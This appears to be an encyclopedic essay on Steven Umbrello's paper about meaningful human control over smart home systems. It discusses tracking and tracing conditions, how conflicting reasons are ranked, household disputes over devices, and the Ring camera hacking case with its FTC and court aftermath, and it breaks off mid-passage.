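# Steven Umbrello on meaningful human control over smart home systems

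## What the paper proposes and where its idea of control comes from

Smart home systems are Internet-connected household devices, such as thermostats, door locks, cameras and vacuum cleaners, that act partly on their own, along with any digital assistant that coordinates them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (2020), the philosopher Steven Umbrello asks how people can stay in control of such systems after handing them the routine decisions of a household. He borrows the term "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. People have this kind of control over an automated system when its behaviour responds to human reasons and someone remains responsible for it. The responsible person need not be the resident, since Umbrello allows control to lie with designers, companies and the state. He also does not require that the resident always be able to oversee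 or override the device.

Umbrello runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a research fellow at the University of Turin, according to 4TU's profile page *Steven Umbrello*. Much of his work concerns how engineers can design for ethical values. He wrote the book *Technology Ethics* (2024), co-wrote a study of care robots for elderly people, and published on the control of autonomous weapons in 2021. The smart home paper, published in the philosophy journal *Humana.Mente* in July 2020, is a conceptual study with no experiment. Umbrello says he has argued only that the approach is conceptually feasible, and he acknowledges that it still needs real case studies.

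Umbrello aims to give a working definition of meaningful human control over smart home technology, to propose value sensitive design as the way to attain it, and to offer a first set of values and design requirements for others to develop. Value sensitive design is a method in which designers identify the values of the people a technology will affect and build for those values from the start. It came out of human-computer interaction, and its practitioners use "values" to mean roughly whatever matters to people in their lives, especially morally. Umbrello makes clear that his definition of control comes mostly from earlier work, in the weapons debate and in two philosophical papers from Delft.

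### The weapons debate

Article 36, a British group that campaigns about the harm weapons cause, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" while examining a defence minister's promise to the House of Lords in March 2013 that weapon systems would always remain under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence called it only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be entirely legal. "Human control" is easy to claim, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over each attack. It wanted the operator to have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, start the attack by a positive action, and be accountable for the outcome.

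Three years later, in a paper for a UN meeting of experts, Article 36 (2016) reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The group uses "meaningful" to mark a threshold somewhere above this minimal involvement. It deliberately left the threshold for states to negotiate, and pointed out that "appropriate" or "effective" would have been just as vague.

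In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had already found that the phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to many parties although nobody had defined it precisely. UNIDIR also recorded a disagreement that matters a good deal for the home. Some people took control to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others thought that good design and predictable behaviour could provide enough control without anyone approving each attack.

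Diplomats still use the term. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General urged delegates from more than 120 states, meeting in Geneva, to move towards a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). Two days later the International Committee of the Red Cross told states to act now if they wanted to keep meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

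One worry behind this idea is the responsibility gap, which arises when an automated system does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, count it among three standing objections to autonomous weapons, along with the claims that robots cannot draw the distinctions the laws of war require and that no machine should decide who lives or dies. They argue that closing the gap by making commanders legally liable for whatever the weapon does may be unfair and hard to enforce in court when a commander lacked the knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity that criminal responsibility usually presupposes. The commander needs real control first, and they share the complaint that nobody had explained in detail what that requires. Lawmakers and engineers need a theory of control to know what rules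 to write and what systems to build.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere in the chain from sensor to action, is not enough for meaningful human control. The person may be able to influence one part of the process while the morally important part happens elsewhere. They may lack the information or the options to do anything useful, like someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light comes on. Or they may have real causal power but not understand what the system can do, or be psychologically unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

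The two look for a better account in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes, so long as they have what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. First, the mechanism that produces the decision must respond to reasons, which means that the person would recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who knows she ought to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot bring herself to do it, does not meet this condition. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well but does not meet this second condition, because somebody else put the mechanism there.

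Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the automated system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, drawing on philosophers who hold that minds extend into tools and surroundings. If this is right, the questions Fischer and Ravizza ask about a brain also apply to a drone or a car. This also explains why they chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which doesn't ground responsibility in a special power that only humans have. A philosopher who did ground it that way would have some reason to think that responsibility disappears whenever a machine decides.

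Reason-responsiveness becomes the **tracking condition**, which requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons for and against acting, however many layers of software lie between the human and the effect. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. A system can therefore have produced good results so far and still fail the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed never to fail. It was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs but not in the husky photographs, so it was not tracking wolves. To do that, it would have to label wolves as wolves and huskies as something else, whatever the background.

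The classifier illustrates only half of what they want, since it doesn't involve anyone's moral reasons. Suppose a commander has decisive reason not to strike if children are near the target. The system must detect children when, and only when, they are there, and it must also change what it does because of the commander's reason. A domestic example, though not one of theirs, might be a heating system that mistakes a flat where nobody is moving for an empty one. It would save energy, but it would also switch off the heating when a resident was ill in bed. They require only a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, so machine learning systems that work by probabilities can qualify.

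Ownership becomes the **tracing condition**. Moral philosophers often trace responsibility back to earlier actions. For example, a driver too drunk to control her car is still responsible for the crash because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, that person would be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's history to everyone who designs, programs, deploys or uses a system. At least one of these people must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system may do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

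The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends any misuse and the relevant knowledge exists, but there is still a responsibility gap. Meeting the tracing condition helps to identify who is to blame after a harm, and it also means that someone has the knowledge and the motive to prevent it.

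They acknowledge two limits. First, the reasons that a system tracks must be human and relevant, but the theory does not specify whose they must be. A system may sometimes disregard its operator and still pass, provided that it follows the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or others along the chain, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. Second, a system can be under meaningful human control and still be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war on an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is clearly culpable. Together, these limits mean that a home device could serve its maker at the household's expense and still count as controlled, if the maker's reasons were the relevant ones. This does not refute the theory, but buyers should not take "under meaningful human control"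 to mean that a device is good.

### From the car to the home

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already wanted to apply meaningful human control outside the military. They note that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) examined cars that drive themselves part of the time while a driver stands by. Umbrello uses their paper as his model.

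Their main case is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. Tesla replied that the driver had not been monitoring the car, despite several warnings to take back the wheel. On tracing, the driver may not have been properly trained to supervise such a car, and the name "autopilot" may have misled him about how much he still had to do. On tracking, the car responded to his immediate commands and would have slowed if he had braked in time, but it could not serve his standing wish to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, could not recognise that he was in no position to intervene, and could not slow down and stop in the emergency lane by itself.

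Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can bring more meaningful human control, provided it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons, including longer-term ones. They also loosen the theory a little, preferring to describe the 2018 paper's conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. Researchers at Delft are still working out how to apply this to vehicles, as in Suryana's dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

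Umbrello adopts nearly all of the 2018 paper's account, but he writes as if meeting both conditions were enough for control, whereas the 2018 paper calls them necessary. Someone who runs the house by voice through an Amazon Echo has operational control, meaning direct command of what a device does at the moment. Umbrello denies that this is enough for meaningful control, because the user may not know why the device does what it does. A designer or a help-desk worker may understand why, and if the system also tracks that person's reasons, that person can have meaningful control. He adds that a fully autonomous assistant might, in principle, satisfy the account even if nobody could intervene in its operation.

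The idea of control has by now changed a great deal from Article 36's version, which required a positive human action before every attack and suggested that long-running weapons might also need some means of being stopped. Umbrello says that the weapons debate equates meaningful control with direct operational command. This understates the campaigners' position, since their own example of insufficient control was a person pressing a button.

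Umbrello does not compare the home with the battlefield or the road in any detail, so the comparison here is not his. A single action usually has much lower stakes at home. When the assistant in his fictional example buys too much broccoli, the harm is a surprising credit card bill. This probably helps his case, because nobody wants to authorise every use of the kettle, and a standard built around individual attacks would make a smart home pointless. But small effects can add up without any single event prompting an inquiry, and some devices can do serious harm, as the hacked Ring doorbell camera at the start of his paper suggests.

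The users are a harder problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on training and licensing, as with military officers and drivers, when they explain how to satisfy the tracing condition. Thermostat owners need neither, and guests and children never chose the system. Either the manufacturer then bears most of the burden of understanding it, or nobody does.

A smart home also usually contains many products. A lock from one company, a heater from another and an assistant from a third may form a combination that no engineer has ever seen. Umbrello wants the whole network of devices to respond to human reasons. But if the system is the whole house, the tracing condition requires a person who understands the whole house, and it is not obvious who that would be.

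A car can follow many traffic rules, which are public, by watching the road, but a home assistant can follow a household's reasons only by learning its private habits. That may mean collecting data on when people sleep, what they eat and who visits. Better tracking may therefore reduce the privacy that residents also have reason to want. Umbrello mentions this tension briefly, saying that designers would have to balance useful recommendations against data privacy.

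## Whose reasons a smart home should follow

The tracking condition requires a smart home's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons, but people have many reasons at once, and these reasons often conflict. Umbrello sorts them using a distinction from the philosophy of action. A **proximal reason** is an intention close to the action, such as wanting the lights dimmed now or the robot vacuum to return to its charging base. A **distal reason** is a longer-term or more general aim, plan or norm, such as saving energy or obeying privacy law.

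Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the difference as one of degree, placing reasons on a "proximity scale" according to how closely they influence what a system does. Only relative position matters, so an order to steer a Mars rover round a crater is more proximal than the plan for the mission, even though the order takes effect about 14 minutes late. Distal reasons are usually more complex too, and contain proximal ones, as a plan to drive home contains many small intentions to turn or brake. One action can therefore serve several reasons. Turning the heating down might serve a resident's wish to feel cooler, her plan to cut her bills and her government's energy policy. The scale also roughly sorts people and institutions, since users typically hold the more proximal reasons and governments express more distal ones through laws.

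### Mary's assistant

Umbrello's main example is a fictional woman called Mary, who fills a small flat with smart devices to escape her chores. Each device needs its own app and account, and managing them is almost as much work as the chores, so she buys a digital assistant to run them all. It learns her habits and orders her groceries. Then her credit card bill shocks her, because the assistant has bought three times as much broccoli as she normally buys at once.

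Umbrello offers two explanations for the assistant's bigger broccoli order. One is that Mary had been buying broccoli more often, and a bigger order, sized to how long broccoli keeps, saved her money. The other is that she had logged a new diet plan in her fitness app. He thinks the order seems to satisfy the tracking condition on either explanation, since it fits both her proximal and distal reasons. But he denies that this makes the control meaningful, because the assistant should also respond to the reasons of manufacturers, cities and states. He also thinks the assistant would be under more meaningful control if it could explain the order.

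This probably concedes too much to the assistant. It is much easier to find a reason of Mary's that fits the order afterwards than to show that the assistant would have ordered something else if her reasons had been different. With enough data about someone, you can find a habit or plan that fits almost any purchase. Mary's shock also suggests that the assistant missed a reason she had not to spend so much. A better test would be to delete the diet plan, or set a grocery budget, and see whether the order shrinks.

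In Umbrello's other example, Mary tells the assistant late one evening to turn her music up to maximum. The assistant raises the volume only to 40%, because the designers programmed it to comply with a local limit on noise after 11pm. It follows Mary's proximal reason only in part, but it responds fully to the distal reasons of the state and the designers. Umbrello says it can therefore still satisfy the tracking condition. He adds that meaningful human control rarely lies with the end user alone.

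### Can more automation mean more control?

Umbrello carries the car paper's claim about automation over to the home. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People have more meaningful control over a system the better it tracks the relevant human reasons, provided that someone also meets the tracing condition.
2. The relevant reasons include distal ones, whether they belong to residents or to others.
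3. A device that only obeys commands serves distal reasons only when somebody remembers to give the right command.
4. A more automated device can serve distal reasons even when nobody is giving commands.
5. So more automation can give people more meaningful control.

Premise 3 seems safe. As Umbrello notes, a traditional thermostat's setting stays the same if the owner forgets or is busy, however much she wants to save energy. Premise 1 is more contentious. Someone who thinks control means being able to step in will say that serving everyone's reasons unasked shows that a house behaves well, but not that it is well controlled. Premise 4 is only that automation *can* help, so each device needs its own evidence.

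Umbrello's wording causes a further problem. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that a car needs better automation to serve its driver's plans as reliably as it already serves her intentions to steer or brake. Umbrello follows them closely, but he says that devices like the Ring doorbell camera should use more automation to respond to people's *proximal* reasons. Taken literally, this ruins the argument, since an ordinary light switch already serves the wish for light almost perfectly. He probably meant "distal", because he has just said that distal reasons are harder to design for, and he soon asks for sensitivity to both kinds. The argument also works much better with that word.

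*The House That Saves Me?* (Henkel, Haesler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how much automation residents would accept. The researchers invited 48 people, mostly students, into a small smart house at the Technical University of Darmstadt. While the participants sorted 200 coloured cubes, the house issued simulated warnings of a gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and dry potting soil. For one group, the house only recommended what to do. For another, it announced an action and gave them 30 seconds to cancel. For the last group, it acted at once, and they could generally stop or undo the action.

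Participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life, but even in danger, 37 of the 48 did not want their home to act completely autonomously. During the gas leak, people felt more in control when the house acted at once than when it waited 30 seconds. During the heat warning, they felt less in control when it acted at once. Henkel and colleagues attribute this difference to whether people agreed with the action. People approved of shutting the windows against gas, but many objected to opening the doors and windows in the heat. This fits premise 1 fairly well, because people felt more in control with fast automation when it did what they had reason to want. But the effect was small (r = 0.22), and people can feel in control of a system that nobody understands.

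The team then showed videos of the house to 16 people aged 19 to 67 and interviewed them. Eight preferred a house that acts unless someone cancels in time, five wanted it to ask first, and three could not decide. One participant pointed out that a person lying unconscious in a fire cannot consent to anything, which is the most persuasive case for premise 3. The median wait participants chose was 7.5 seconds before closing the windows in a suspected fire, two minutes before turning on the sprinklers, and 24 hours before buying a new air filter. Some wanted the house never to buy the filter without consent. The samples were small and the dangers imaginary, but the answers suggest that people would give Mary's assistant much less freedom to buy things than to shut off the gas.

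### When reasons conflict

A system that responds to many people's reasons needs some way to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm as an illustration:

- Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal reason.
- Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply it to a fictional driver called John, who passes a crash on his way home and would rather not stop. He pushes the accelerator, but the car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help. A legal duty to rescue is more distal than both his wish to accelerate and his plan to get home. They acknowledge that this policy favours safety over individual freedom, and that a different algorithm could give users more control.

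The rules work reasonably well for Mary's music. In the afternoon, her wish for full volume conflicts with nothing, so she gets it. After 11pm it conflicts with the noise law, so the first rule blocks it. This does not yet produce 40%, because neither rule covers partly satisfying a reason. The designers have to interpret Mary's command as a wish for the music to be as loud as possible, and the loudest legal volume then satisfies both rules. The assistant doesn't need to understand any of this, because the designers can build in a cap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply similarly to critics who doubt that machines can recognise reasons, saying that the "system" includes the people who design it.

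Neither paper discusses the harder case of a manufacturer that wants to sell more. Suppose the company behind Mary's assistant earns a commission on groceries and aims to increase sales over the long term. Mary asks for one head of broccoli. Her request is about as proximal as a reason can be, whereas the company's aim covers many years and all its customers. Because the two conflict, the first rule blocks her request and the assistant orders three. Mary's own plan to spend less on food does not help her if the company's aim is more distal than her plan. Applied mechanically, the algorithm gives the company's sales target the same priority over Mary's reasons as it gives a law.

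The obvious reply is that a sales target is not a *relevant* moral reason. This seems right, but then the result depends mostly on which reasons designers judge relevant before they use the scale. A reason's distance from an action is a poor guide to how much it should count. These designers will also often work for the company that set the sales target. In *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025), several team members reported that companies frequently put business interests before users' privacy. Consumer law could outrank the sales target, but only where legislators had anticipated the problem.

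Umbrello acknowledges part of this difficulty when he says that the ranking of users', designers' and states' reasons is unsettled. He expects that the state's reasons will probably override residents' immediate wishes and perhaps their longer-term plans. He thinks this may often be justified, but he wants other scholars to examine the tension. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the choice of reasons a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. That's fair, since a theory of control does not have to settle how much power a state should have.

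### Homes with more than one resident

Mary lives alone, so her assistant never has to choose between residents. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 46 parents and children about how they use energy. In one family, Brandon, an engineer, capped the water heater at 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. His wife Ashley found this far too cold. In winter she raised it to 50°C, and he would turn it back down. She complained that he did not respect the temperature she wanted. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the heater herself before each shower.

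The two-rule algorithm seems to favour Brandon, because avoiding waste is a general aim and Ashley just wants a hot shower now. But Ashley could also describe her reason as a standing aim to be comfortable in her own home. Two distal reasons then conflict, and the algorithm gives no clear answer. It gives an advantage to whoever can present a preference as a principle. A cleverer heater might recognise who was in the shower and adjust itself, which would be a point in favour of automation, though Brandon would presumably still object to the 50°C setting.

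Elsewhere the person who set up the technology had the advantage. Tyler sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not use the voice assistant to turn on the lights in the morning, and she thought the assistant was broken. Heather needed her husband's phone to change the air conditioning schedule. Another mother, Nicole, asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She answered that the family has to agree first and that someone always has to compromise. Hong and colleagues warn that automation can turn one person's preference into the household's default. They suggest showing whose comfort a setting serves and requiring the family to reaffirm defaults from time to time.

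The study also gives some reason for caution about premise 4. Ten fathers used automatic schedules for the air conditioning in their children's bedrooms. Brandon and Ashley's daughter fell asleep at a different time each night, so Ashley had to wait and then activate the shut-off by hand. The automation served the family's plan to save energy only because Ashley noticed when her daughter was asleep. The families were mostly well-off and from northern Taiwan, and some of their "smart" appliances could not connect to other devices, so we can't infer from the study how common such problems are. It does show that the ranking problem starts inside the home, before any company or state gets involved.

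Research on other households supports this. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites earlier findings of tension between the people who own and configure devices and household members with little say. The Chinese product teams described conflicts between parents and teenagers, hosts and guests, and employers and domestic workers. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) argues that designers should give vulnerable occupants ways to raise concerns and use shared controls.

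*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes one household agent designed to handle such disagreements among several kinds of user. The final prototype scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 among 36 users, who were very satisfied with how it resolved conflicts. But satisfaction scores do not show that the less powerful members of a family were treated fairly. One participant wanted to lock their settings so that their sister could not change them. This is sensible, but Brandon could make the same request about the water heater.

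### Reasons and reasoning

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the word "reasons" is ambiguous in an important way. A **motivating reason** is something a person believes favours an action and acts on, while a **normative reason** is something that actually favours it. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it, but not the normative reason she thinks she has.

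Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory's plausibility comes from accounts of personal responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on motivating reasons all the time, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If a system needs the same kind of responsiveness, it should follow the reasons people have rather than their reasoning.

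He cites Umbrello's paper as an example of this mistake, quoting Umbrello as saying that a climate control system should vary with people's moral "reasoning". The quotation joins two sentences, and in the one about climate control, Umbrello writes that the system should follow "human reasons to act". But Umbrello also defines reasons as anything that can prompt human behaviour, including objectives and strategies, and often uses "intentions" as a synonym. The criticism therefore still holds, even if the quotation overstates it.

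The distinction affects how much broccoli the assistant should order. Suppose Mary has logged her diet plan but forgotten that she leaves for a fortnight's holiday tomorrow. Her plan calls for a large order, but she needs none, so an assistant that checked her calendar would serve her better. The danger is that a company could claim to know what Mary really has reason to do and overrule her for her own good. Veluwenkamp's view doesn't require this, because Mary's request is plausibly itself a normative reason, and often a strong one, though designers would have to decide how strong.

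His other argument concerns responsibility, and has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

A reason is agent-neutral if it applies equally to anyone in the same circumstances. My reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it is that she is *my* mother, and agent-neutral if it is only that the visit would produce happiness. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, the neighbours' need for sleep is as much a reason for Mary to keep the music down as it is for the designer or the state, so we could not tell which of them was in control by observing that the speaker responds to it. Veluwenkamp concludes that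 the theory, as its defenders originally presented it, is incompatible with any view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would rule out many versions of consequentialism. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would then need a new justification for the theory. Or they could assign responsibility using only the tracing condition, not tracking, an option he finds most plausible. This last option suits the smart home quite well, but Umbrello would lose part of his argument about the music. The volume limit might follow the state's reasons, but this alone would not show that anyone in government had control of Mary's speaker.

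The objection has drawn few direct replies. Veluwenkamp mentions that one of the authors he discusses suggested equating proximal reasons with motivating ones and distal reasons with normative ones. He rejects this because people can be mistaken about their long-term plans as well as their immediate wishes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) is the closest to a published reply. It defends using "reasons" loosely to cover goals, values, norms and intentions, which lets designers adapt the theory to different settings. But Kozlovski leaves open whether systems should track normative reasons, motivating reasons or both, so he does not really answer the objection.

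Kozlovski also raises a difficulty of his own. The relevant reasons may not favour a single best action once someone has weighed them all. Even if an assistant had complete information about Ashley and Brandon's comfort, their bills and the energy wasted in the pipes, there might be no decisive reason to set their water heater to 42°C rather than 50°C.

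## Who understands the device and answers for it

Someone has to understand a device and answer for what it does, even if everyone agrees on whose reasons it should follow. Umbrello approaches this through the case of John Baker Orange, of Alabama. In July 2019 Orange paid about $249 for an outdoor camera from Ring, Amazon's home security company, and put it over his garage. Later that year a stranger spoke through the camera to his three children as they played basketball, commenting on their game and encouraging them to come closer. Orange sued in December. In his *Complaint for Damages, Equitable, Declaratory, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), he says he had a "medium-strong password" but did not know about two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. He turned it on after the incident.

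Umbrello applies the tracing condition to the case by asking who understood both the camera and their own responsibility for it. Orange does not seem to qualify, because he apparently did not realise that a stranger could get into the camera. Umbrello suggests he may also have misjudged his ability to run such a device. But Umbrello thinks Ring contributed to this. Ring did not tell Orange that two-factor login existed, and telling him would also have hinted that break-ins were possible. The camera also did not warn him of unusual activity or adapt to how much he knew about security.

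As a result, two of Orange's distal reasons conflicted. He wanted to automate and improve his home's security, and he wanted his family to be safe. A security camera should serve both aims, but this one gave a stranger a way to reach his children. Umbrello concludes that Ring's design left a responsibility gap, because the company knew things about the camera that Orange did not, and it was unclear how responsible each was for its use.

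Umbrello wrongly says that Ring did not ask customers to create a password. He adds that this may have made login security seem like nothing to worry about. But Orange's complaint lists choosing a password as a step in creating an account, and Orange objects that Ring required only a basic one. The error doesn't affect the point about two-factor login.

### What Ring knew, and what it paid

Official documents now give much more detail about what Ring's staff knew, though mostly as allegations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, sued the company in May 2023. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that attackers compromised the accounts of about 55,000 US customers between January 2019 and March 2020, by trying passwords leaked from other websites or using software to guess them. In at least 910 accounts they went further,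 for example by watching live or stored video. One hacker propositioned and threatened an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility.

According to the FTC, Ring had plenty of warning:

- Attackers tried leaked passwords on Ring accounts several times in 2017 and 2018.
- Between September 2017 and April 2019, Ring received four reports through its reward scheme for security researchers that its login pages were open to such attacks. One researcher had guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without Ring noticing.
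- An outside security firm pointed out that Ring's password rules were weak. Customers could choose "abcd1234".
- In a 2019 document, Ring employees wrote that the company had "unwittingly" helped the hackers by having no defences in place.

Ring introduced two-factor login in May 2019, two months before Orange bought his camera, so he was wrong to believe that Ring had not offered it. But the FTC says the company did little to encourage customers to use it, and fewer than 2% did that year.

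Ring and the FTC settled, and according to the FTC's announcement, the order required Ring to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring neither admits nor denies the allegations. In a public response, Ring disagreed with them, denied breaking the law and said it had dealt with the problems well before the FTC's inquiry. It also pointed out that it had made two-step login mandatory in 2020.

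In April 2024 the FTC sent 117,044 payments totaling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each, and it sent a second round in August 2025. It puts the refunds from both rounds at more than $5.4 million, less than it sent in the first round alone, presumably because some people never collected their money. It has since begun sending bank payments to those who missed out.

### Is it enough that the company understands?

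If the FTC's allegations are true, some of Ring's staff understood how strangers could get into the cameras, while the Orange family had no protection. On a quick reading, the staff's understanding satisfies the tracing condition, which needs only one suitable person anywhere along the chain.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the person who understands the risk must also recognise their own responsibility for it. Ring could have had the same problem as the weapon whose programmers left responsibility to the commanders. Its engineers may have known that the login was weak but assumed that customers would protect themselves with good passwords. After the attacks, the company publicly pointed to passwords that customers had reused from other services. The customers took responsibility for their homes but overrated the camera. If nobody at Ring both understood the risk and recognised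 their responsibility for it, there was a responsibility gap, as Umbrello says.

But the definition also accepts someone who is "in the position to understand" both things. Ring's managers had a history of attacks, reports from researchers and the results of security tests to go on, so they were very likely in a position to foresee that parents would blame them. The employees who wrote that Ring had helped the hackers seem to have actually recognised the company's part in the harm. If the allegations are true, the tracing condition was probably met by 2019, some people at Ring were at fault, and Umbrello understates their responsibility when he speaks of a gap.

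The camera was still not under meaningful human control, because it failed the tracking condition, at least with respect to Orange's reasons. It let in a stranger whom he had every reason to keep out. But the case shows how little the tracing condition protects a household by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the tracing condition to prevent harm, but someone who could have understood the danger and never thought about it has no motive to prevent it. The looser wording makes it easier to find someone to blame, but it makes the condition less effective at preventing harm.

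Umbrello quotes the full definition, which requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding, but he does not apply that requirement when he discusses Ring. He writes that someone must understand the system's capacities "and thus" realise that they are accountable, as though the second followed from the first. The programmers in the military example, however, understand the weapon and do not feel accountable. Umbrello then discusses how to divide responsibility between Orange and Ring as a whole, without asking which person at Ring met the condition.

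The court's order requires Ring to keep one or more qualified employees in charge of a privacy and security programme for 20 years, and to report on it to a responsible senior officer at least once a year. Ring must also assess the risks every year and hire independent assessors every two years. These measures regularly inform the people responsible for the cameras' security about what could go wrong. The order is a better example of designing for the tracing condition than anything in Umbrello's discussion of the case.

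Orange may have had some responsibility too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that checking. Designers therefore have a duty not to make the user's checks impossible or unduly difficult.

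By this standard, Orange should perhaps have looked through his camera's settings. But he alleged in his complaint that Ring did not alert users to attempted logins from unfamiliar addresses or show them how many people were logged in to an account. The FTC also alleged that customers had no way to discover Ring's security failures themselves. If these allegations are true, Ring bears most of the responsibility.

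### People who never bought the device

Orange's children had even less chance to check anything. Their father chose the camera, and only he could have changed its settings. Other children were in the same position, and their legal status became an issue when Orange's lawsuit merged with similar ones.

Ring argued that everyone suing it had accepted its terms of service, which required disputes to go to private arbitration rather than to court. In June 2021, in *In Re: Ring LLC Privacy Litigation*, the US District Court for the Central District of California sent buyers who had created accounts to arbitration, but not twelve children and an elderly woman in a nursing home, none of whom had bought anything. A guardian's agreement to the terms did not bind them. Law Street Media's *Court Redirects Most Ring LLC Privacy Litigation Plaintiffs to Arbitration* explains that Ring had failed to prove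 that these 13 people ever agreed to arbitrate.

The court found no evidence that the buyers knew about the arbitration clause, but it was enough that the sign-up pages would have alerted a reasonably careful user to the terms. The tracing condition can similarly be met by someone who is only in a position to understand, though here being in that position counted against the buyers.

Children also sued Amazon over recordings its Alexa assistant had made in their homes. According to the law firm Willkie, Amazon argued that the children were bound by the arbitration clause their parents had accepted, but the court again sided with the children.

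These rulings let people who never bought a device go to court, but did not decide whether the companies had done wrong. The Ring litigation ended in a class settlement, which the court approved in May 2024. *In re Ring LLC Privacy Litigation* (2024) defines the class as people who bought a Ring device or created a Ring account. People who had done neither did not benefit from the settlement or give up any claims under it. Mealey's *Proposed Settlement Of Ring Privacy Lawsuit Provides Only Injunctive Relief* (2023) reported that the deal offered no damages, only court-ordered changes to Ring's conduct. Orange was not among the five named plaintiffs who received $5,000 each for their work on the case.

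The FTC's refunds likewise went to account holders, so a child whom a hacker had threatened received nothing directly. The tracing condition has a similar gap, because it requires that somebody can answer for a device but not that the people the device harms can make them do so. A visitor or a child might know that a company was responsible and still have no practical way to hold it to account.

### Black boxes and explanations

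Umbrello accepts that most residents will never understand their devices well. He calls such a device a "black box", meaning its inner workings are hidden from the user. In his view, a designer or help-desk worker who understands the device can have the control that the user lacks, provided that the device tracks their reasons and they are responsible for how it behaves.

This division of labour is sensible up to a point. Few people could explain how their boiler works, and they are usually right to rely on someone who can. But insiders' control over a device can threaten the people who live with it. The FTC alleged that before September 2017 Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch any customer's videos. Over about three months in 2017 one employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. A colleague reported him, and her supervisor at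 first replied that it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. Umbrello would rightly deny that this man's reasons were relevant moral ones, but a household still has grounds to ask what the people who understand its camera can do with it.

Umbrello would address the black box problem by having an assistant explain the same action differently to a designer and a resident, because they know different amounts about the system. He would even accept an explanation of Mary's broccoli order that only specialists could understand, who would then answer her questions. This would help the specialists meet the tracing condition, but it would help Mary only if she could reach them and they were willing to answer.

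Norval and Singh (2024), in *A Room With an Overview*, asked people what they would want to know about their own smart homes. The research had three parts:

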